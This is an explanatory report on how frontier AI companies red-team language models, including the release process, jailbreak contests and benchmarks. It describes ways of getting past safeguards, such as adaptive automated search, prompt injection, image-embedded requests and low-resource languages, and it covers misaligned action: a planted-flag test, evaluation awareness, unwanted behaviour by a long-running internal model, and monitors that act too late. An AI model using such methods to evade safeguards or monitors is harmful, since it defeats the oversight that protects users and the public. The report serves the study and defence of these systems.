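# Red-teaming at frontier AI companies: how it works, why it misses serious problems, and how to check whether safety promises are kept

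## What red-teaming is and where it comes in a model's release

Red-teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI model or product. People or purpose-built programs try to make the system behave harmfully so that its developer can fix any faults they find before release. Frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, red-team their new language models. A language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and answers in text. The newest ones also write code and operate other software.

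Much of the effort in red-teaming goes into attacking safeguards, the measures a company uses to prevent harm from a model. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, and banning accounts. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should have blocked. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a forbidden area, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question.

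Testers call the effort to draw out the most a model can do, or the worst it will do, elicitation. Weak elicitation can make a model look less capable or less harmful than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the company's most capable public model to that date, describes its capability results as a lower bound because better prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal behaviour that testers didn't see.

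### Where the practice came from

The term "red-teaming" comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using red teams to probe the security of classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts for similar work.

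Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan before anyone committed to it, and they criticize AI companies for mostly using it to attack systems they have already built. Their description of what the companies do seems right.

Red-teaming was first used on language models only recently. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another, a chatbot version of Google DeepMind's Gopher. *What is red teaming?*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, describes the procedure. The attacking model wrote questions, and a scoring program kept the ones likely to draw a harmful answer. Gopher then answered them, and the scoring program picked out the harmful answers. The researchers generated roughly 500,000 opening questions this way and looked for offensive language,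 leaked data and bias against groups. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published by Ganguli and colleagues the same year, covers methods and how the results change with a model's size.

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022. The 41 it recruited came from fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education, and they tested early versions of the model as well as versions with safeguards still in development. Microsoft, which was building Bing Chat on GPT-4, ran two rounds of testing. More than 20 of its specialists explored the raw model, and later more than 50 attacked the product in weekly sprints. The second round found new risks even though the team started with a list from the first, and Microsoft concluded that both the raw model and the product need testing. Within about a year, concern had shifted from rude chatbots to weapons. In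 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, whom it taught to jailbreak its models, to find out whether a model could help someone cause biological harm.

### Two official definitions

The Frontier Model Forum defines red-teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. This definition is broad enough to include tests of harmful capabilities in which nobody attacks the system. It also doesn't specify who does the probing, how hard they try, or which findings should delay a launch, so a company could meet it by giving two employees an afternoon or by hiring forty experts for six months.

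President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* in the Federal Register (2023), defines red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". The testing "often" takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and dedicated red teams "most often" do it with adversarial methods. These features are optional, and without them the definition would describe most software testing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also notes that the definition is not limited to security and does not strictly require an adversary, unlike the usual definitions in the security trade. The order's examples of flaws include "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" as well as misuse, so the definition can cover a model that goes wrong without a malicious user. But it sets no minimum level of effort and doesn't require any response to what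 testers find.

The order was revoked after about 15 months, according to the Longterm Wiki, but its wording has lasted longer. Majumdar and colleagues' 2025 working definition is close to a paraphrase of it.

### Neighbouring kinds of test

Because the official definitions are so loose, other kinds of work often go under the same name.

In benchmark testing, researchers give every model the same fixed set of tasks and compare the scores. For example, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI testing company Gray Swan, reports results on 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how well the safeguards of 54 models hold up against requests for help with chemical weapons. A red-teamer instead reads each answer and changes the next attempt in response. In practice the two methods overlap, because Gray Swan draws its attacks from public red-teaming contests, and companies routinely turn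 a red-teamer's discoveries into fixed tests they can rerun cheaply.

Capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not it would agree to do it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, written by specialists for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Astra scored 55.78%, above a threshold of 31% that approximates the 80th percentile of human experts. OpenAI then recalculated the score with every refusal counted as a correct answer and got 63.11%. Capability evaluators correct for refusals because a refusal can hide what the model is able to do, whereas someone attacking the safeguards is testing whether the model refuses. A team's name doesn't reliably show which kind of work it does. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, for example, describes its purpose as understanding the full extent of AI systems' capabilities.

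Ordinary penetration testers try to break into computers and networks. At an AI company, they might try to copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without ever putting a question to the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers on cyber red-teaming and 99 on AI red-teaming. All of the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. Sinha and colleagues think this division is a mistake, because a real attacker targets the weakest part of a system, whichever profession is responsible for it.

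Auditing checks a company's claims and conduct against evidence. For example, OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met its severity criteria. An auditor would ask for the organisations' logs, find out which version they attacked and for how long, and check when OpenAI wrote the criteria, rather than look for a jailbreak they had missed. If OpenAI had published a commitment about such tests, the auditor could also judge adherence, meaning how far the evidence shows the company did what it committed to do. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who does this kind of work inside the company, with access to internal models, records or staff.

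### Misuse and misaligned action

Testers look for two different kinds of harm. In misuse, a person wants forbidden help and gets it. In misaligned action, the model itself acts against its instructions or beyond its authority, and there need be no malicious person involved at all. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, treats these as separate routes to severe cyber harm and points out that misaligned action can do damage during development too, when the only people using the model are the company's own staff. An Anthropic system card likewise puts malicious use of agents and the assessment of the model's alignment in different chapters. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools.)

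To test for misuse, the tester plays the attacker and a grader reads the model's responses. In a test for misaligned action, the tester instead sets a legitimate task, leaves the model some way to overstep, and watches whether it does. OpenAI built one such test from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model must break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI planted a second flag in the surrounding test machinery, where the model was not supposed to look. The assigned problem might be impossible, and the planted flag was easier to reach. Astra never attacked it. This is a clean result, meaning that the testers observed no failure, but OpenAI warns that it provides limited evidence about other tasks.

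If a red-teamer had instead sent the same model thousands of disguised requests for malicious software, and the model had refused them all, the red-teamer would have learned almost nothing about how it would handle the planted flag. Nobody in the flag test asks for the flag, so the model has no request to refuse. Any fault would show up in a long record of commands, and perhaps not in the final answer.

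Tests for misaligned action that use only honest instructions can also miss misuse, because the tester never plays a determined liar. A model could stay strictly within its authority and still give dangerous laboratory advice to someone who passes for a vaccine researcher, because as far as the conversation shows, it is doing what its user asked. Training a model to follow its user more faithfully could plausibly make it less likely to do things nobody asked for. But it could also make misuse easier, since misuse relies on the model being too obliging.

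Sinha and colleagues observe that misalignment differs from the usual threats in computer security because the software itself is the adversary, and that the closest parallel is the insider threat. A bank needs locks against burglars and separate checks on its cashiers, who may know when the inspector is coming. Similarly, a model may recognize that it is being tested. This recognition, whether stated or inferred, is called evaluation awareness, and OpenAI lists it among the reasons for caution about Astra's alignment results.

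Prompt injection belongs partly to both kinds. Someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads the text follows them against its user's wishes. The malicious person is someone other than the user, and the harm comes through the model's actions.

### The order of a release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because the published record covers most of the steps.

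Training comes first. As the company's researchers develop a model, they save versions of it called snapshots, which may differ from the version the public gets. The company decides who may test which snapshots. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe the trade-off between testing early and testing late. An early snapshot without safeguards can inform the first rounds of safety work, but it is awkward to use and gives testers little information about the safety of the eventual product. Only the released system has every safeguard in place, and by then the public is already using it.

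Developers then test the model internally. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Staff measured its capabilities, and red-teamers attacked the model together with its safeguards. The red-teamers could see the model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers) and the internal safeguard policies, neither of which outside attackers can see. Automated attackers did a large share of the red-teaming. One measured portion used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only computing by the model under attack. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Google DeepMind also combines automated tests with manual red-teaming by specialist teams, and much of the industry's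 testing still stays inside the companies.

Outside organisations then test the model, each with a limited assignment. For Astra, the security firm Irregular measured hacking ability, and SecureBio checked whether the biological safeguards refused harmful requests and let harmless ones through. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, studied how well the model can be monitored through its written reasoning. Gray Swan tried prompt injection. The four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks through an interface that showed them which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt.

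Testers often report the results of such attacks as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader judges to have produced harmful output. These figures depend heavily on the number of tries. Gray Swan's 8.5% for Astra is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds.

The company is responsible for fixing the problems that testers find. Testers hand over transcripts of their attacks so that engineers can reproduce them. Before fixing a problem, staff must decide whether the behaviour breaks an existing policy. Ahmad and colleagues note that sometimes no policy covers it and the company has to write one. The company may then train the model further, change a filter or limit who gets access.

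Retesting is necessary because every fix changes the system slightly, and earlier results describe the old version. OpenAI's staff reran old jailbreaks against Astra, tried systematic variations on them and searched for new ones. They found some, added mitigations and went on testing.

People other than the testers decide whether to release a model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews an internal report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The group and leadership both follow the company's safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Under this framework, Astra counted as "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. At Anthropic, the corresponding step is to choose an AI Safety Level, and the company released Claude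 Opus 4.6 under Level 3.

The company releases a system card with the model, which reports its tests, the risks and the safeguards. The company writes the card itself and may leave things out. The safeguards section of Astra's card, for example, summarizes the internal report and omits details that could help an attacker. The company can also change the card after publication. OpenAI amended Astra's card on three dates in its first month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test.

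After release, monitoring systems and the staff behind them take over the work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes this stage as protection against misuse and misalignment at scale, and Astra has separate systems for each. Against misuse, a fast classifier flags conversations on dangerous subjects, a slower model checks the flagged ones and can block a reply, and accounts that repeatedly break the rules face review or a ban. Against misaligned action, another monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and can pause the task. Red-teaming continues, with a team on call to deal with new jailbreaks. OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can happen before the misalignment monitor intervenes, because the monitor runs alongside the agent's work and does not approve each step in advance.

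## Choosing the threats, the testers and the access they get

Before anyone attacks a model, staff at the company decide what the testers should look for, who the testers will be and which version of the model they will get. OpenAI calls each scoped effort of this kind a campaign, and its November 2024 white paper on external red-teaming, by Ahmad and colleagues, sets out the steps in order. The company picks the harms it wants tested and recruits people to suit them. After choosing a version of the model, it gives the testers an interface, instructions and a format for reporting what they find. Staff then sort the results and turn the useful ones into repeatable tests. Each of these decisions limits what the campaign can find.

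### The list of harms

A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, how, and to whom. Ahmad and colleagues suggest pairing each area of testing with starting questions. In cybersecurity, testers might ask where the model changes how fast or expensive an attack is, or how much expertise it takes. OpenAI's own staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results and know how the model was developed. Outside testers then narrow or widen the list. The priorities differ between products; for GPT-4, they included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI worried more about misinformation and bias.

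Microsoft's AI Red Team identifies which harmful outcomes would matter, then works backwards to how someone could cause them. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from them. The first is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. For example, a small model that can't read encoded text doesn't need testing with encoded attacks, and a model that summarizes patient records deserves more attention than the same model helping someone write a short story.

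Besides attackers, Microsoft's testers play ordinary users, including people who are grieving or thinking about self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user stumbles on it than when an attacker has worked to extract it. Yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

Any list of harms leaves out the ones its writers didn't think of. Open-ended testing is the usual remedy, and it sometimes works. Testers of GPT-4o's voice feature found that the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, and OpenAI built safeguards and a new test in response. But in July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. According to OpenAI, a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted, and tests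 designed for shorter tasks may not reveal it. Staff noticed the problem only because they were monitoring a limited internal trial.

Academic researchers have gaps in their lists too. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) sorted 104 research papers by the kind of harm they dealt with. Sixty-nine covered only harms whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 were limited to harms that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information. Fourteen covered both kinds and two covered neither. They regard this as misdirected effort, partly because training models against disputed harms makes them refuse harmless requests. But the count depends on a debatable classification. Feffer and colleagues put answers about bomb-making among the disputed harms, and a company worried about weapons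 would surely object.

### The people who test

Feffer and colleagues also examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by companies. The systems tested included Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and several models at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some organisers handpicked experts, some recruited a crowd, and some used language models as attackers.

Crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harms that take longer to draw out may have gone entirely untested. Experts had more time and freedom, and in two of the six cases red-teaming lasted six or seven months before release. But Feffer and colleagues warn that the choice of experts can introduce its own biases. They suggest combining the two kinds of team, and note that nobody in their sample had given a crowd open-ended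 instructions and generous resources.

Expertise also affects whether a tester recognizes a dangerous answer. Microsoft's team found that a language model could judge whether a reply contained hate speech but was less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so the team had to bring in specialists for those subjects. Ahmad and colleagues expect judging answers to get harder, because as models improve at a science, people need to know more about it to assess the risk of what the models produce.

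People from one discipline tend to ask similar questions. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of adversarial prompts, all of whom had a background in computer science. Twenty described red-teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts. Nineteen worked only on single exchanges, in which the tester sends one message and judges one reply, so they would miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. Only three worked in industry, so the study is better evidence about public datasets than about companies' private tests.

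Most of those datasets are also in English, and most come from institutions in richer countries. Microsoft's team tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well, although the later stages of training had used only English. But all four languages have plenty of text for a model to learn from, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say the result needs checking in languages with less. The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues includes several papers in which researchers got past safeguards by using such languages. Translating an English test wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a remark that is harmless in one country may be an incitement in another.

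Companies must also decide how many outside testers to bring in. Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent experts make results more trustworthy by reducing conflicts of interest, though they admit that early access may give those experts an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Feffer and colleagues think an internal team will probably never recommend blocking a release, while an external team might recommend it but often has no power to enforce it.

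### The version of the model

Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access, which differ in how many safeguards are in place.

| What the testers get | What they can find out | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| A model before release, without safeguards | Which dangerous abilities are emerging, early enough to influence further training | How safe the finished product will be, and often the full extent of the model's abilities |
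| A model before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses as intended, and what later training has added to its abilities | How the finished product will behave |
| A model before release, with safeguards in the model and the surrounding system | Whether measures such as filters stand up to attack | Whether the company will detect abuse and act on it after launch |
| The released product | How everything works together, including tools and the enforcement of rules | Anything in time to protect the first users |

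A test at one level can't replace a test at another, and what testers find in an early snapshot may no longer apply by launch. In 2025 The Decoder reported that a former technical employee of OpenAI had called it bad practice to test snapshots, also called "checkpoints". OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may well be true, but an outsider would need access to both versions to check.

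Testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to find out how much help an attacker could get at worst. A jailbreak may reveal what the model would otherwise refuse to provide, but if every jailbreak fails, testers still don't know what a better attacker would get. The rawest snapshots may perform worse than the finished model, so testers need a version with all the later training except the training to refuse. Ahmad and colleagues note that versions without safeguards are non-standard and that a company may have to train one specially. They add that thorough elicitation may require deeper access than any of their four levels, and auditors ask for even more access.

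OpenAI has not always published results from that kind of work. The Decoder pointed out that in its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI described how an older model, GPT-4o, had managed a particular biological task after fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), but gave no such result for the newer models.

Testers can also miss faults because they get the model without the software that normally surrounds it. In one Microsoft operation, the team found that an outdated component in an AI video-processing application would let an attacker reach the company's internal resources through an uploaded file. Nobody would have found this by talking to the model. In another operation, the team discovered an application's internal functions and went on to extract private user data, which a tester with only a chat window could not have done. The type of input also matters. A model that accepted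 both text and images usually refused requests for illegal content when they came as text, but often complied when they came inside an image.

Majumdar and colleagues think companies concentrate on the behaviour of individual models and neglect how models interact with users and other software. They also object to testing only what a company has already built. A red team that joins when someone first proposes a product can still ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never be allowed to do.

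Testing the whole system makes the results harder to interpret, however. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to a group of interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result. Testers therefore need more runs to be confident in their findings as the tests get closer to real use. Testing the bare model and the complete product separately, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat, at least makes it easier to locate the fault.

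### The instructions

Testers with programmatic access can run large numbers of attempts automatically, while those using the ordinary consumer product stay closer to what real users experience. OpenAI has also built platforms that show several answers to the same prompt side by side. Testers record each finding in a set format, typically with the conversation, the kind of harm, a severity rating and the reason for it. This makes findings easier to reuse in later tests, although Ahmad and colleagues concede that the format will have to change as conversations grow longer and models operate other software.

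The instructions testers receive matter more than one might expect. To discover new risks, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions. To check known risks, it may specify the subject, the threat model and how to present results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on how much such choices change what testers find.

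One study reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that their instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including length, the presence of examples and whether they defined harm. It then used a language model to rewrite five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human testers. Each rewritten version targeted one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, or harm to a person's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only the general category, the middle one named loss of life, and the most detailed named instructions for making a particular poison.

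This produced 45 sets of instructions. The researchers gave each to the same attacking model, which wrote 100 attacks per set and tried them on five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results. Another language model scored every response out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a successful attack.

Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the least detailed instructions, 16.1% with the middle level and 17.3% with the most detailed. These differences were small overall, but they were larger for some models and types of harm. With GLM-5.2, the largest of the target models, success on physical harm fell from 13.9% with the least detailed instructions to about 5% with either of the more detailed ones. A company that used only the more detailed instructions would have formed a much better impression of that model. On psychological harm, however, the most detailed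 instructions worked best across the five targets.

Some of this may be because a tester with broad instructions can succeed with fairly mild material. The researchers acknowledge that their success rates combine harms of different severity, so the results don't show that broad instructions are better at finding the worst harms.

Attackers also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%, against 14.4% without them) and less often when they included definitions of harm (15.1%, against 18.7%). Medium-length instructions did worse than either short or long ones. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers compared five existing documents instead of adding or removing examples and definitions themselves. Other differences between the documents could explain the gaps.

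Feffer and colleagues then found that, on average, switching the target model changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.31, and switching the kind of harm changed them by a factor of about 1.24. The main patterns held when they repeated the experiment with a more capable commercial model, first as attacker and then as target. All the attackers were AI models, however, and people might respond differently to the same instructions. Still, if the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model, a reader who sees a success rate without the attackers' instructions can't tell which of those choices produced it.

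### The charge of "security theater"

Two years before the experiment, Feffer and colleagues had argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a display of protection that reassures the public without making it much safer. Their six case studies gave this some support. The exercises often had vague goals. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases and never disclosed the full cost. They also said so little about their fixes that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the problems had gone away. Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

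However, Feffer and colleagues directed this charge at the claims people make for red-teaming, not at red-teaming itself. In all six cases, red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The survey also relied on public documents, and Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do better work in private. Disclosure has improved somewhat since then. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI named several of its outside testers and estimated the computing used for part of its automated testing.

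As a remedy, Feffer and colleagues propose questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. They ask which version is under test, whether the testers' resources resemble a real adversary's, who is responsible for the fixes, and what level of risk would be acceptable. The last question is probably the most important, because a company that answers it beforehand will find it harder to decide later that whatever the testers found was tolerable.

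### Time and money

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, as Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes, and described testing as less thorough, with fewer resources for reducing risks. According to Windows Central, the story also said that GPT-4's testers had up to six months, and that some of the model's dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months in.

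OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation does save time on tests that already exist, since a computer can run thousands of them overnight, but it can't save much time on a problem that nobody has identified. In the company's own white paper five months earlier, Ahmad and colleagues had said that human testers are especially useful where no reliable benchmark exists yet and nobody has enough experience with a new system to design one.

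Outside evaluators were making similar complaints more than a year later. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often had to share a single connection that limited the number of requests, so they couldn't run large evaluations in the time available.

Good tests have also become expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One frontier company dismissed the problem and suggested letting its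 model search for new flaws on the open internet.

Cheap tests are still worth doing. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and that jailbreaking most models costs little. They doubt that any system can be made unbreakable, so they recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair until breaking in costs more than it's worth to the attacker. A few days of testing may well find the simple attacks, but it provides much less evidence about a patient, well-funded attacker who can keep trying for months after launch.

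Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, attributes the short deadlines and limited access to companies letting evaluators in voluntarily. He told Axios that an evaluator has to "stay on their good side". This makes it awkward to ask for more time. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wants testing to start earlier, arguing that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, well before any public launch.

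In September 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outside groups assess its models during training. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. The usefulness of the offer will depend on those terms, since an evaluator who starts months earlier could still have to use the same shared connection.

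*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, by annawang (2026), a member of the online forum LessWrong, proposes a more demanding rule. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor. It would then have to wait a fixed number of days before its staff could use that version for anything except safety testing. The wait might be ten days at first and eventually as many as 90. An auditor could make exceptions in an emergency.

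The fingerprint would help with the snapshot problem by establishing exactly which version the waiting period covered. The developer could continue training in the meantime. Annawang considered forbidding that too, but feared that companies would then submit fewer versions for testing. The proposal's weakness is that a waiting period guarantees testers only time, so a company could comply with a 90-day rule and still give them too little computing power, or a model without its tools.

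## Searching for attacks by hand and by machine

A tester with a model and a list of harms still has to find inputs that make the model fail. There are too many possible messages to try them all, so testers search by trying one, judging from the reply how close it came, and adjusting the next. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most attacks that adapt to their target as versions of one loop: propose inputs, score the results, select the best, and update the method for proposing more.

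The search goes faster when the score carries more information. A partial answer suggests that an attempt came close, while a bare refusal shows only that it failed. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attackers: those who see only the model's final text, those who also see the probabilities it assigns to possible words, and those who can inspect its internals. OpenAI's outside testers of GPT-6 Astra had this kind of advantage over an ordinary attacker because they could see which layer of the safeguards had stopped them.

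### Experts, crowds and programs

An expert working by hand makes relatively few attempts but can learn a lot from each. A chemist can tell whether an evasive answer still contains useful information, and a security specialist can guess from a refusal which filter blocked the message.

In a public contest, hundreds of these searches run at the same time. The organisers set the targets and often offer a bounty, a payment to anyone who achieves a stated result. Contests are good at finding rare attacks because only one entrant has to succeed. For the same reason, the organisers can't learn much from a win about how hard the attack would be for anyone else.

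When one model attacks another, it can write a batch of independent attempts or read each reply before writing the next attempt. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods at OpenAI, allowing the same number of tries for each. The attacker succeeded more often when it could revise its attempts, especially when it had many tries.

Nasr and colleagues used stronger automated search methods. Their genetic algorithm kept a pool of attacks and had a language model write variations on the best ones. They also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacking model's weights after each round to make it more likely to write the kinds of attack that scored well. What the model learns this way carries over to later campaigns, whereas an attacker that works from a prompt alone starts each one from scratch.

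Gradient methods use the target's internal values to calculate which changes to the text would raise the score. Similar methods had beaten image-recognition systems with little computation and far more reliably than people could, so researchers hoped they would work as well on language models. The results were mostly disappointing, because a small change in wording can shift a language model's behaviour unpredictably. One well-known gradient method takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to tune a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

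### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

The fixed tests that companies rerun on each new version consist of attacks that worked on earlier models, so they involve no search for new ones. The people who build a defence have usually seen these attacks, and some even train the defence on them. A low attack success rate then shows mainly that old attacks have stopped working, but a real attacker who is blocked will try something else.

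Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, measured how large this error can be. They attacked 12 recent defences, using whichever method looked most promising for each. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

| Kind of defence | How it is supposed to work | Success of attacks that adapt |
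|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt (3 defences) | Reminds the model which instructions to follow | 95% or more against all three |
| Training on known attacks (3) | Teaches the model to resist collected examples | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate model blocks suspicious text | Above 90% against three, 71% against the other |
| Hidden checks (2) | A test that the attacker doesn't know about exposes manipulated text | Bypassed one every time; 76% against the other, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

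The gap was widest where the developers had relied on a standard benchmark. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The genetic search succeeded 96% of the time on the same tasks.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the contestants broke every one of a selected group of scenarios and defences, while the automated search broke 69%.

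These attackers had the advantage of plenty of computing power, and when they attacked the filters, their search could also use the filter's confidence score, which a company would be unwise to show to the public. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence by itself, although they report that combining several filters didn't stop their attacks. They also warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they didn't test every defence on the same tasks.

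They argue that a security test should determine whether a defence can hold, and that a few days on rented processors isn't much of an obstacle to a serious attacker. This seems right for testing whether a defence is secure. But a company may have a more modest aim, such as making an attack cost more than it is worth, which Microsoft's red team recommends. For that purpose, the effort behind a successful attack matters as much as the success rate.

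### The contests over Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's tests of a safeguard in early 2025 give some idea of how much effort from attackers a strong one can withstand. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's paper, describes a system in which separate models check the text going into and out of the chatbot. The developers wrote a "constitution" of rules about permitted and forbidden content. They used it to generate training examples in many languages and styles, as The Decoder explained, and trained the classifiers on those examples.

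Anthropic then invited outsiders to break a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could use any method they liked. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that drew detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task, an average of about 16 hours each, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

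Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his weblog to the all-or-nothing target because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. But there is a reasonable case for Anthropic's choice. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about leading attacks on safeguards at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Davies explains that his team looks for universal jailbreaks because a seriously harmful project takes many exchanges with a model. Someone who gets one toxic answer by luck is still far from completing one. Even so, the contest's headline result doesn't show whether participants typically got one answer out of ten or nine out of ten.

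Anthropic also ran an automated test of the classifiers against 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. According to The Decoder, the system refused only an extra 0.38% of harmless requests but needed 23.7% more computing power.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration with eight questions. It drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 interactions. The system held for five days, and then four people got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak. The demonstration wasn't an exact repeat of the earlier contest, so the two results don't contradict each other. But it would have been overconfident to treat the earlier 3,000 hours without a winner as proof that no universal jailbreak existed.

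Anthropic has since developed a successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026). People again attacked the system, with support from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked various versions.

### How long a safeguard lasts

UK AISI measures how much expert time its staff need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests for help with biological misuse, the older system took 10 minutes to break, using an attack that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours, and the expert had to invent a new attack. UK AISI has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

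This roughly 40-fold difference comes from one pair of systems tested on one of the most heavily defended subjects, and part of it arose because a known attack happened to work on the older system, so the UK government's description of it as an improvement between model generations is too broad. Davies calls time a rough measure and also gives much less favorable comparisons. One model took his team about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

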